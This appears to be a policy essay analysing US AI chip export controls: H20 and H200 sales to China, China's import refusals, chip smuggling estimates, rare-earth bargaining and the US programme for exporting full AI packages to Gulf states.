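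At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the H200 decision "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He also rejected Huang's comparison with telecoms. In remarks summarised in Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*, he said that spreading American equipment abroad may have made sense for older technologies, but that AI has far greater strategic consequences.

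Patel compared chips to enriched uranium, which is a closer match than finished weapons because it also has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" because China can make chips itself. But China can make only a few, and a country that can produce a little enriched uranium still gains a lot from buying much more.

Huang and Patel disagreed more fundamentally about whether there is a safe amount to sell. Their example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Huang said Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China already had, so refusing to sell more chips would not prevent China from building a similar model. Patel replied that every additional chip would help China. He said that American laboratories had been the first to build such a model, which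 gave companies time to repair their software, and that an attacker who can run a million copies of it is more dangerous than one who can run a thousand.

Patel's reply is stronger for the next few years. Even if Huang is right that China can train such a model, extra computing power is not harmless, because it still matters when China does so and how many copies it can run. Huang himself wants America to have the most chips and to have them first, which assumes that quantity and timing matter.

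Amodei's argument has weaknesses too. He acknowledges that Chinese companies can use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one, to get within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. Refusing to sell chips therefore protects a smaller lead than the difference in computing power suggests. The policy also gives China a strong reason to build its own industry, although China would probably try anyway. Like Huang, Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. But Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), so his position is inconvenient in some respects.

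### A limit tied to Chinese chips

Lutnick described two policies in the same interview. One was to sell chips a step ahead of China's, and the other was to sell America's fourth-best chip. The two policies can soon allow different chips, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year. The administration later defended selling the H200 partly because it was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chip. By that rule, Nvidia could sell the B300 in 2027, when Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 960, should have a score of about 16,000, less than a third of the B300's.

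John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted to tie the limit to China's progress instead. He proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in an August 2025 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Under it, Nvidia could sell chips that were at most a "marginal improvement" on the best chip China could make in commercial quantities. The Commerce Department would compare chips on total processing performance, performance for their size, memory bandwidth and the speed of their connections to other chips. The intelligence agencies would assess every year what China could make.

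Moolenaar also proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's, counting both the chips it made and those it bought. Without this cap, China could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Chinese customers could rent chips in American data centres up to the same technical limit, but the data centre owners would have to check customers' identities, record what they ran, and refuse military users and anyone trying to train a leading model.

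The proposal addresses the main fault in the case for sales, its lack of any limit on what China gains, but would be difficult to apply. The government would first have to decide which Chinese chip to use for comparison. The H200 has 32 per cent more processing power than the 910C, which some officials might call marginal. But if the 910C does not count as Chinese-made because its main parts came from Taiwan and South Korea, the comparison would be with the 950DT, which has half the H200's processing power. The result would also depend on the measure used, since the H20 is far weaker than the 910C at processing but has 25 per cent more memory bandwidth.

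Officials disagreed about this in December 2025. The White House approved sales of the H200 partly because it believed that Huawei's CloudMatrix, a system of 384 linked chips, performed as well as an Nvidia system with 72 chips. In another letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar objected that the Huawei system needed more than five times as many chips, and that China could not make enough of them. He added that Huawei had an interest in sounding competitive. If the Chinese government wanted better American chips, it could exploit such a rule by exaggerating what its companies could make.

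The intelligence agencies could also misjudge how many chips China makes. Moolenaar's August letter cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. CFR thought 800,000 was a very aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate, but Epoch now believes Huawei made about that many. Suppose America has 100 units of computing power and China is therefore allowed 10. If officials think China has made 4 units when it has really made 8, they will let it buy 6, and it will end up with 14.

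The 10 per cent cap also works against the aim of keeping China dependent, because each additional chip Huawei makes takes the place of an American one. If China made 9 units, Nvidia could sell it only 1, and if China made 10, Nvidia would have to leave the market. Sacks and Huang want to compete hardest when Huawei is growing, but a cap that protects the American lead would reserve more of the Chinese market for Huawei as its output grew.

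## What happened when chip sales to China reopened

The American government has let Nvidia resume sales of AI chips to China twice since July 2025. Both times, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out, even though many Chinese companies wanted them. It let in a few only after the shortage of training chips became too damaging.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. The administration reversed itself in July, then in August set a condition that Nvidia and its American rival AMD give the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds from sales to approved Chinese buyers. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that the government had not yet published a rule to put this into effect. Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July,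 but thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of them in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter to October, out of total revenue of $57 billion (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025).

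Refusing the H20 cost China fairly little, because the chip is poor at training. The much stronger H200 was a harder test.

### Two governments' permits for the H200

Trump agreed to H200 sales to China in December 2025, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming denial. A US laboratory had to test the chips. Nvidia had to show that American customers would not face shortages, and it could send China at most half as much H200 computing power as it sold at home. Buyers had to prevent military users from accessing the chips.

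The government's share rose to 25 per cent. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected its share through an import tariff. Nvidia had to ship the chips from Taiwan to the United States, where the government could charge the tariff, before sending them to China (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But China's main planning agency also had to approve every purchase, and it approved hardly any. On 14 July Kessler told a House committee that Nvidia had shipped a "very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial"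 (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

China was already loosening its policy on American chips. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, wrote that it planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts thought the aim was to ease a shortage of chips for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Officials still wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

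ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each in August. The Chinese government wanted most of the remaining chips to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* in Tom's Hardware. In November, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), described a large stock waiting there. The reported quantities come mostly from unnamed people in the trade.

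| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| American allowance, at up to 100,000 for each of about ten buyers | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Total that China might approve, as reported in July | Under 200,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |

The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much processing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China is short of computing, so leaving them in storage shows how much its government will give up to avoid depending on Nvidia.

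### Nvidia stops shipping

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over smuggled chips. Five days later his interim replacement, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

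Kress also disclosed that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, although in August it had told investors to assume none. Those sales were only about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. At the price of about $24,000 implied by earlier comparisons, $2.4 billion would buy about 100,000 H200s. That is more than the reported deliveries to the mainland, so some of the chips Nvidia counted as sold may be among those in Hong Kong.

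China's import policy alone could explain the halt, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to a full warehouse. But Washington was also tightening its chip controls. That same week, the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and new limits on remote access.

Huang's return on 23 November did not restart the shipments. On the same day, the American government blacklisted Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. According to *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026), the Chinese state-backed *Global Times* warned readers not to take his return as a sign that chip controls would ease. By early December, Nvidia had announced no new H200 sales to China. Analysts in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expected the new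 Democratic Congress to push for tighter controls while the White House tried to keep relations with Beijing steady. A Chinese official planning several years ahead would have to assume that any permission might not last.

### How much China still depends on Nvidia

Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips fell from 95 per cent to zero. By the autumn of 2026, it was above zero. If Nvidia sold 100,000 H200s in the quarter to October and Huawei produced about 220,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of its expected output for the year, Nvidia supplied roughly 30 per cent of the two companies' combined computing power. This estimate leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, and Nvidia's share fell again when shipments stopped.

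Both governments were restricting sales, so market share is a poor measure of dependence. Orders for a chip that needs no American licence better show what Chinese companies want. One such chip, the RTX Pro 5500, is a graphics card for powerful desktop computers and is much weaker than Nvidia's best data-centre chips. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, and total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia could make at most 3 million in 2027 for the whole world, and told partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for.

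These orders probably exaggerate demand, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times what it needs. But there are also firm contracts. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) reports that one company listed in Shenzhen agreed to buy 20,000 cards. A year earlier, Chinese companies had turned down a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it cost too much for its performance. Chinese regulators reportedly also told them to stop buying it. After Nvidia discontinued the card, its price in China doubled.

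Companies want the new cards mainly for inference, which Chinese officials would like them to run on domestic chips. This suggests that the shortage affects inference as well as training. The unfilled orders also give Huawei a chance to win sales, since Nvidia will probably give much of its manufacturing capacity to Rubin, its newest data-centre chip.

By late October, a server with eight H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase also suggests Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips, though some of it may reflect the worldwide memory shortage.

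Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. Its site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November Epoch AI estimated that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the chips were equally easy to use together, a training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take more than 14 months at Horinger. Epoch AI attributes the difference to Huawei's low chip output and its chips' poorer energy efficiency.

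China has made more progress with inference. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips in 2025. In December 2026, it said Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek has also published its inference code for Ascend for other companies to use. Every service that moves to Ascend reduces what the United States could threaten to interrupt.

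China therefore depends on Nvidia mainly for growth, and more for training than for inference.

### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies also get Nvidia chips that the American government has forbidden them to buy. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips" inside (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

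The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. A million H100s would have more processing power than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The total could be higher still if some of the chips are newer, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

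SemiAnalysis compares the number of AI chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). For years, far more chips have left factories than it has found in those data centres. The 1.5-gigawatt total relies on the firm's own data, much of it from private sources, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Public trade statistics provide partial support. China reports importing 75 times as much Taiwanese server equipment by value as Taiwan reports sending to China. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan because the server was made there. The gap shows that a lot of equipment passes through other countries, but much of it could be ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

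Nanos and colleagues use price to separate the two. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026. They estimate the suspicious trade that year at $11 billion or more. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, which would need around 0.33 gigawatts. The 2026 trade data can therefore account for roughly a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years and from routes these figures don't cover, such as re-exports from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source.

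Even if the true figure is half as large, smuggling has probably brought China many more advanced chips than the licensed H200 trade. Buyers also value Nvidia's products enough to pay a large premium and take legal risks. But dependence on smuggled chips gives the United States very little control, because American officials cannot offer to keep the supply flowing in return for a concession, and they do not know who has the chips or what the chips are being used for.

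The United States can still hurt these buyers by enforcing its rules better. After the November licence requirement, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server deliveries to four South-East Asian countries, and banks put loans for some data centres there on hold. A crackdown like this can slow China down, but it is an awkward bargaining tool because promising to relax it would mean tolerating crime.

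### Why China held back

Huang blames the American bans for China's move towards its own chips. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia again complained of "outdated" controls when Chinese companies rushed to order the RTX Pro 5500. The sequence of events gives Huang's explanation some support. Before October 2022, Nvidia had almost the whole market, and Chinese laboratories had no strong reason to struggle with Huawei's software. The H20 ban of April 2025 then showed that Washington could stop sales even of a chip designed to meet its own rules. The ban raised *p*, the buyer's estimate of the chance of a cut-off, three months before American officials asked Chinese companies to come back.

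China wanted its own chip industry long before that. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan the next year. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. In late 2023, China told government offices to phase out American processors, although American companies could still sell those freely. Supporters of export controls conclude that China would have sought independence whatever the United States did.

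However, building an industry is different from refusing imports. Until 2022 China subsidised its chipmakers while letting its companies buy nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia. It started refusing chips it badly needed only after the bans, so the bans probably explain that change better than a plan from 2014 or 2015.

Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" may have hastened China's move against the H20. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that some senior Chinese leaders had found his comments insulting, and that regulators then moved to discourage H20 purchases. The regulator summoned Nvidia 16 days after he spoke, which fits that account. A better explanation than the insult is that Lutnick had publicly confirmed what the sales were for, which helped Chinese officials who already opposed them. An insult can't easily explain why China was still blocking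 the much more useful H200 a year later.

China relaxed its policy on chip purchases in July 2026 because Chinese chips could not meet the demand for training, but it asked each company to justify its order. This suggests that China was not simply pursuing self-reliance. A government would act this way if it needed foreign chips for a few years but did not want companies to depend on them.

Several kinds of evidence could help separate these explanations:

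- If China needs Nvidia only as a stopgap, its import approvals should shrink as Huawei's output grows. If approvals keep rising even when Chinese chips are plentiful, the dependence is deeper than its officials admit.
- If American bans caused the refusal, China should restrict foreign AI chips more than comparable products that Washington never banned. The 2023 order on office computers counts against this, although by then the chip bans may have made officials wary of all American processors.
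- If the risk of another cut-off is the main obstacle, a believable promise of long-term supply should increase purchases. The United States has not made one, and after three changes of policy in 2025 it would struggle to.
- Records of the Chinese government's discussions in the two weeks after Lutnick's interview could show whether he changed a decision or only provided a reason for one.

China already wanted independence, and on the evidence so far, the bans seem to have made it much more willing to accept the hardships involved. Lutnick's words probably mattered least. Ending the bans would not necessarily bring back the old dependence, because Chinese officials have now seen how quickly the policy can change.

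### What Washington asked for

The American government never publicly threatened to withhold the H200 unless China met a demand. Instead, it asked for a 25 per cent charge, which on $2.4 billion would raise about $600 million. That revenue is useful, but it gives the United States no influence over China's military or its AI companies. Kessler pressed his staff to approve licences faster, which suggests that officials were not holding them back to win concessions.

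A threat would have been weak anyway. The United States could only have stopped deliveries that China was mostly refusing.

Washington did use the H20 in a bargain, but as a concession. Lutnick said in July 2025 that renewed sales of the chip were part of the deal under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. The earlier ban had therefore given the United States something to trade, which supports Doshi and McGuire's point about scarcity.

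China had used its own leverage much more directly. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need in small amounts for the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Deliveries slowed, and in May Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week.

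The United States retaliated by halting exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. This was the clearest American use of supplier leverage in the dispute, and it did not involve AI chips. In June the two governments agreed that China would resume issuing rare-earth licences and the United States would lift these restrictions.

In October, after Washington extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it, China announced much wider controls. Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October. China then suspended the new controls for a year, while the United States suspended the blacklist extension for the same period and halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods. It is hard to say which side gained more, but China won a delay to an export control, a kind of policy that American governments usually say is not negotiable.

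The earlier model explains why rare-earth magnets make a better threat than AI chips. A car factory needs new magnets for every vehicle and may hold only a few weeks' supply, so *s*, the time it can run on its stocks, is short. A new source takes years to build, so *R* is long. China earns little from magnets compared with the value of the cars that use them, so it can afford to stop selling them. A data centre, by contrast, keeps running after the last chip delivery, and a halt in sales could cost Nvidia billions of dollars.

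China's threat also encouraged its customers to reduce their dependence on it. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company did not expect its large new magnet plant to start up until 2028, so American manufacturers will probably remain exposed to another Chinese cut-off for some time.

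## Exporting the American AI stack to other countries

Most countries have no company like Huawei and cannot make AI chips, so they should be easier than China to tie to American technology. The Trump administration wants to sell them every layer of it, from chips to applications. Gulf governments have been eager to buy the chips, but buying American chips may not lead countries to buy American models, since the same chips also run Chinese ones.

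### What counts as a full stack

On 23 July 2025, Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. His order states that the United States must ensure that American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide" (the White House's *Executive Order 14320*, 2025). Dean Ball, the order's main staff author, later described a great deal of confusion inside and outside government about what "the stack" meant (Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*).

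The department gave its own definition in April 2026, when it invited companies to apply. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), companies apply in groups, each led by an American firm. A group must offer something in all five layers and meet each layer's rule.

| Layer | Who may supply it |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, networking and cloud services | Any mix with at least 51 per cent American content by value in the hardware, though officials may accept less |
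| Data pipelines and labelling | Anyone outside the "countries of concern", such as China |
| Models | Owners that are at least 51 per cent American, with no stake held from a country of concern |
| Security | Anyone outside the countries of concern |
| Applications | Anyone outside the countries of concern |

Under the hardware rule, a group must make reasonable efforts to have 51 per cent of the hardware's value come from manufacturing in the United States, but missing the target does not disqualify it. A strict requirement would be awkward, because most of Nvidia's processors come from Taiwan and most of the memory used with them comes from South Korea.

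The rule on models is looser for open-weight models. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company installs, adapts and supports it, unless its developer is from China or another country of concern. The department can also make an exception for a "National Champion Enterprise", a foreign company that supplies the models or most of the hardware in a package for its own country. A package for France, for example, could use models from the French developer Mistral if the commerce secretary decided this served American interests.

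All these rules apply to the sellers. A customer may buy only some of the layers, such as the chips without the American models. In November 2026 the department announced a second route for groups formed around a particular deal. These groups need to offer only the layers the customer wants.

### From 78 applications to 33 packages

The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a senior Commerce official, said this was three times as many as expected and called AI exports "a race America has to win". Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the work (IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)).

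In its call, the department had promised a decision within 60 days of a complete application. It named the first 33 groups on 16 November, 139 days after applications closed. By then officials had started writing "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI", and had renamed the programme to match.

Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups, and several lead more than one. Selection brings government support but no export contract, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The sellers can also get faster export licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders, but the call guarantees neither a licence nor a loan.

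*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which sells business software, illustrates the risk of approving such deals. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), the company leads one of the 33 groups and says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If the programme helps Salesforce sell to governments that would have bought its software anyway, it adds nothing to American influence.

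Under the call, a proposal is stronger if American help could decide whether a customer buys from the United States or from a country of concern. But that is only one consideration, and the department said it would select every proposal it found to be in the national interest.

### Chips for the Gulf

The administration has negotiated its deals with the Gulf states government to government. These deals give a better idea of what buyers want and what Washington asks for in return.

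During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the two sides announced plans for very large AI chip deals. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) reported a first phase of 18,000 Nvidia chips for Humain, Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company. The administration was also considering selling the Emirati company G42 the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027. News reports put the total for the UAE at up to 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres there.

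The approvals that followed in November 2025 were much smaller, at up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a larger deal, made with Qatar a year later. The table's last column assumes that every chip performs like Nvidia's B300.

| Buyer or operator | Approval | Approximate equivalent in H100s |
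|---|---|---|
| G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 chips (November 2025) | 120,000 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips (November 2025) | 120,000 |
| QAI, Qatar's national AI company | Up to 100,000 chips through 2028 (November 2026) | 340,000 |
| American companies in Qatar | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028 (November 2026) | 680,000 |

These are upper limits, and deliveries can be far lower. One of the few delivery figures comes from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences issued by the Biden administration. That is about the computing power of 6,800 H100s.

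Qatar's deal limits the number of chips, so it allows more computing power with each new generation. If QAI bought Nvidia's Rubin chips, its 100,000 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. The department values the deal at "tens of billions of dollars". At Epoch's estimate of $40,000 for a B300, 300,000 chips would cost only $12 billion, so officials are probably assuming newer chips or including the servers around them.

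Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in 2025 that more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. QAI would be just under that threshold with B300s and far over it with Rubins. But frontier data centres have grown since then, and one that could have trained a leading model in 2025 may be too small to do so in 2028. Gulf companies are also short of AI researchers.

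### Who runs the data centres

The kind of leverage the United States has depends on who owns the chips. If an American company owns them and runs the data centre, it can stop serving a local customer at once, and the American government can order it to. If a foreign company such as G42, Humain or QAI owns them, the government can only refuse to license more.

Two-thirds of the Qatari chips will go to American operators. In the UAE, the Emirati company G42 is building the first large data centre at a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Humain is building its own data centres, although it also has American partners.

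Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer that large shipments go to American subsidiaries or joint ventures, because officials could then hold an American company responsible. They concede that even American companies can see only some of what customers do with rented chips. The host government also has some leverage, because it controls the land, the power supply and the police. An American company with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi has good reason to want the two governments to stay on friendly terms.

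### Security conditions and concessions

Qatar must control who enters the data centres and who uses the chips remotely, and check customers' identities. The Commerce Department says it will monitor this continuously and that its earlier deals in the region had similar requirements. The Exports Program adds few requirements for buyers. Its sellers must describe how they will protect the systems they provide and which American security standards they will follow.

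Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed much stricter conditions. A company that received many chips would have to cut its financial ties to China, remove Chinese equipment, get American permission before passing chips on, and regularly report where the chips were. The proposal would bar Chinese customers from using the chips remotely to train advanced models or do military work, but would let them rent chips for other purposes, since that keeps them dependent on foreign data centres.

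Washington won one of these concessions before the 2025 deals. Under pressure from the Biden administration, G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and it agreed to remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. G42 did not yet have the chips that the United States was using as leverage, and a supplier of durable goods has the most to withhold before delivery.

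The Trump administration has put more emphasis on money. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and to finance American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home. Trump's 2025 agreement with Qatar was for an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, more than five times Qatar's annual GDP. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy caution that such totals often include projects already under way, and that trading chips for investment that never arrives would be a mistake. They would have given priority to limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, which the department's announcement of the Qatar deal does not mention.

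The United States would enforce its terms mainly by threatening to refuse further licences. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call this its strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. The threat is weaker in the first years of a deal, because a Gulf company's chips are nearly all new, unlike the mixed-age fleet in the earlier calculation. The company could lose its supplier and still have most of its computing power three years later. But it would lose the chance to grow, which matters a great deal to governments that want AI to replace some of their oil income.

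### Chinese models on American chips

Officials who favour exporting the full stack often compare AI with 5G mobile networks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that countries bought Huawei's networks because the United States could not put together a competing package. The comparison fails in one important respect, AI Frontiers explains, because AI chips can run almost any model. Of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Huawei's 5G equipment, by contrast, requires Huawei's software, much as a Rosatom reactor needs fuel assemblies made to fit it.

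Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, show that customers can use American chips and cloud services without using American models. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the cloud market. Yet at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. A provider downloads the model's published file, loads it onto Nvidia chips and charges users for the answers. Nvidia also helps companies run several Chinese models.

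Suppose a Brazilian company pays an American provider $100 for answers from a Chinese model. The provider keeps part of it and spends the rest mostly on chips, electricity and data centre space. The Chinese developer may get nothing, although some developers do charge. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, requires companies that offer Kimi K3 and have annual sales of more than $20 million to negotiate terms with it. The United States therefore keeps most of the revenue from chips and cloud services but loses what an American model developer would have earned. It also loses some of the influence over the model's behaviour that Trump's order was meant to spread.

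Chip exports can also favour Chinese models more directly. AI Frontiers argues that many companies and governments want open-weight models because they can adapt them and keep their data private, and most of the best ones are Chinese. A country with spare chips may also rent them out, and the largest foreign customers have been Chinese developers. ByteDance and Alibaba have rented large numbers of American chips in Malaysia, a practice that the Commerce Department restricted in November 2026. The new rule does not stop anyone else from running a published Chinese model.

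Refusing to export chips would not solve this problem, however. Amazon can serve DeepSeek's model from data centres in the United States, so Chinese models would still reach foreign users, perhaps at a higher price or with slower responses. They spread mostly because they are good and free to download. American developers could compete by publishing better open-weight models, but they could not withdraw those models either.

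Ball foresaw that the United States might help pay for foreign data centres that ended up running Chinese models. He suggests that American model developers build and run data centres abroad together with chip companies and operators. OpenAI already does something like this through OpenAI for Countries, which also offers versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. In such a deal the operator's contract, rather than the chip, commits the customer to an American model, and only until the contract ends. A government that owns its chips has no obligation to run American models.

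### The case for exporting anyway

Defenders of the policy can reply that chips and cloud services are worth selling even if the customer uses a Chinese model. The revenue goes to American companies, and a data centre full of Nvidia chips gives local engineers a reason to learn CUDA. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, described the goal as "Winning the AI race = market share." When the Commerce Department opened the programme, William Kimmitt, its official in charge of trade promotion, added the aim of having the next generation of AI infrastructure rest on "American technology, standards, and values" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026)).

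A buyer that the United States turns away may also go to China. David Sacks warned that China was already exporting Huawei chips with DeepSeek models to poorer countries, and that unless the United States made an equally easy offer, "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world". AI Frontiers replied in December 2025 that Huawei was not exporting AI chips and could not meet demand in China.

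Sacks's warning still looks premature for large orders. If all of Qatar's 300,000 chips perform like the B300 and arrive over two years, Huawei would have to supply the equivalent of more than half its expected 2026 output each year to replace them.

China could fill small orders more easily. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using 3,000 Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model, but withdrew the statement a day later. Exporting 3,000 chips would hardly affect supply in China, and Beijing might consider the influence worth giving them up. Many of the countries that American officials hope to win over would need orders closer in size to Malaysia's than to Qatar's.

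The defenders' argument will probably get stronger, because Huawei should have more chips to export by the end of the decade. Customers who have already built on Nvidia's software would then be harder for Huawei to win over. This is a reason to sell early to countries that want a modest number of chips, but a much weaker reason to sell a single Gulf company enough chips to train a leading model.

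### How buyers protect themselves

Governments that want AI without depending on a foreign supplier call their goal "sovereign AI". American officials have adopted the word. In the April statement, Kratsios promised the world a "trusted, sovereign AI stack", and in his next sentence he called America the "indispensable engine" of AI for its partners. Armada, a San Francisco company that leads one of the 33 groups, calls itself "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company" (Armada, 2026).

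The risks that an American AI package protects against depend on what the customer owns. A data centre on the customer's soil keeps its data in the country and would keep running if American supply were cut off, but it could not expand without American licences. A government that uses a hosted model has less protection, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026, when the US government made the company withdraw its two strongest models for almost three weeks.

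Some buyers spread their orders among several suppliers. Humain has signed deals with Nvidia and two of its American rivals, AMD and Qualcomm, which protects it if one company raises its prices or runs short of chips. But the American government can refuse licences for all three. To guard against that, Humain would need a supplier outside American control, and no such supplier has many leading chips to sell.

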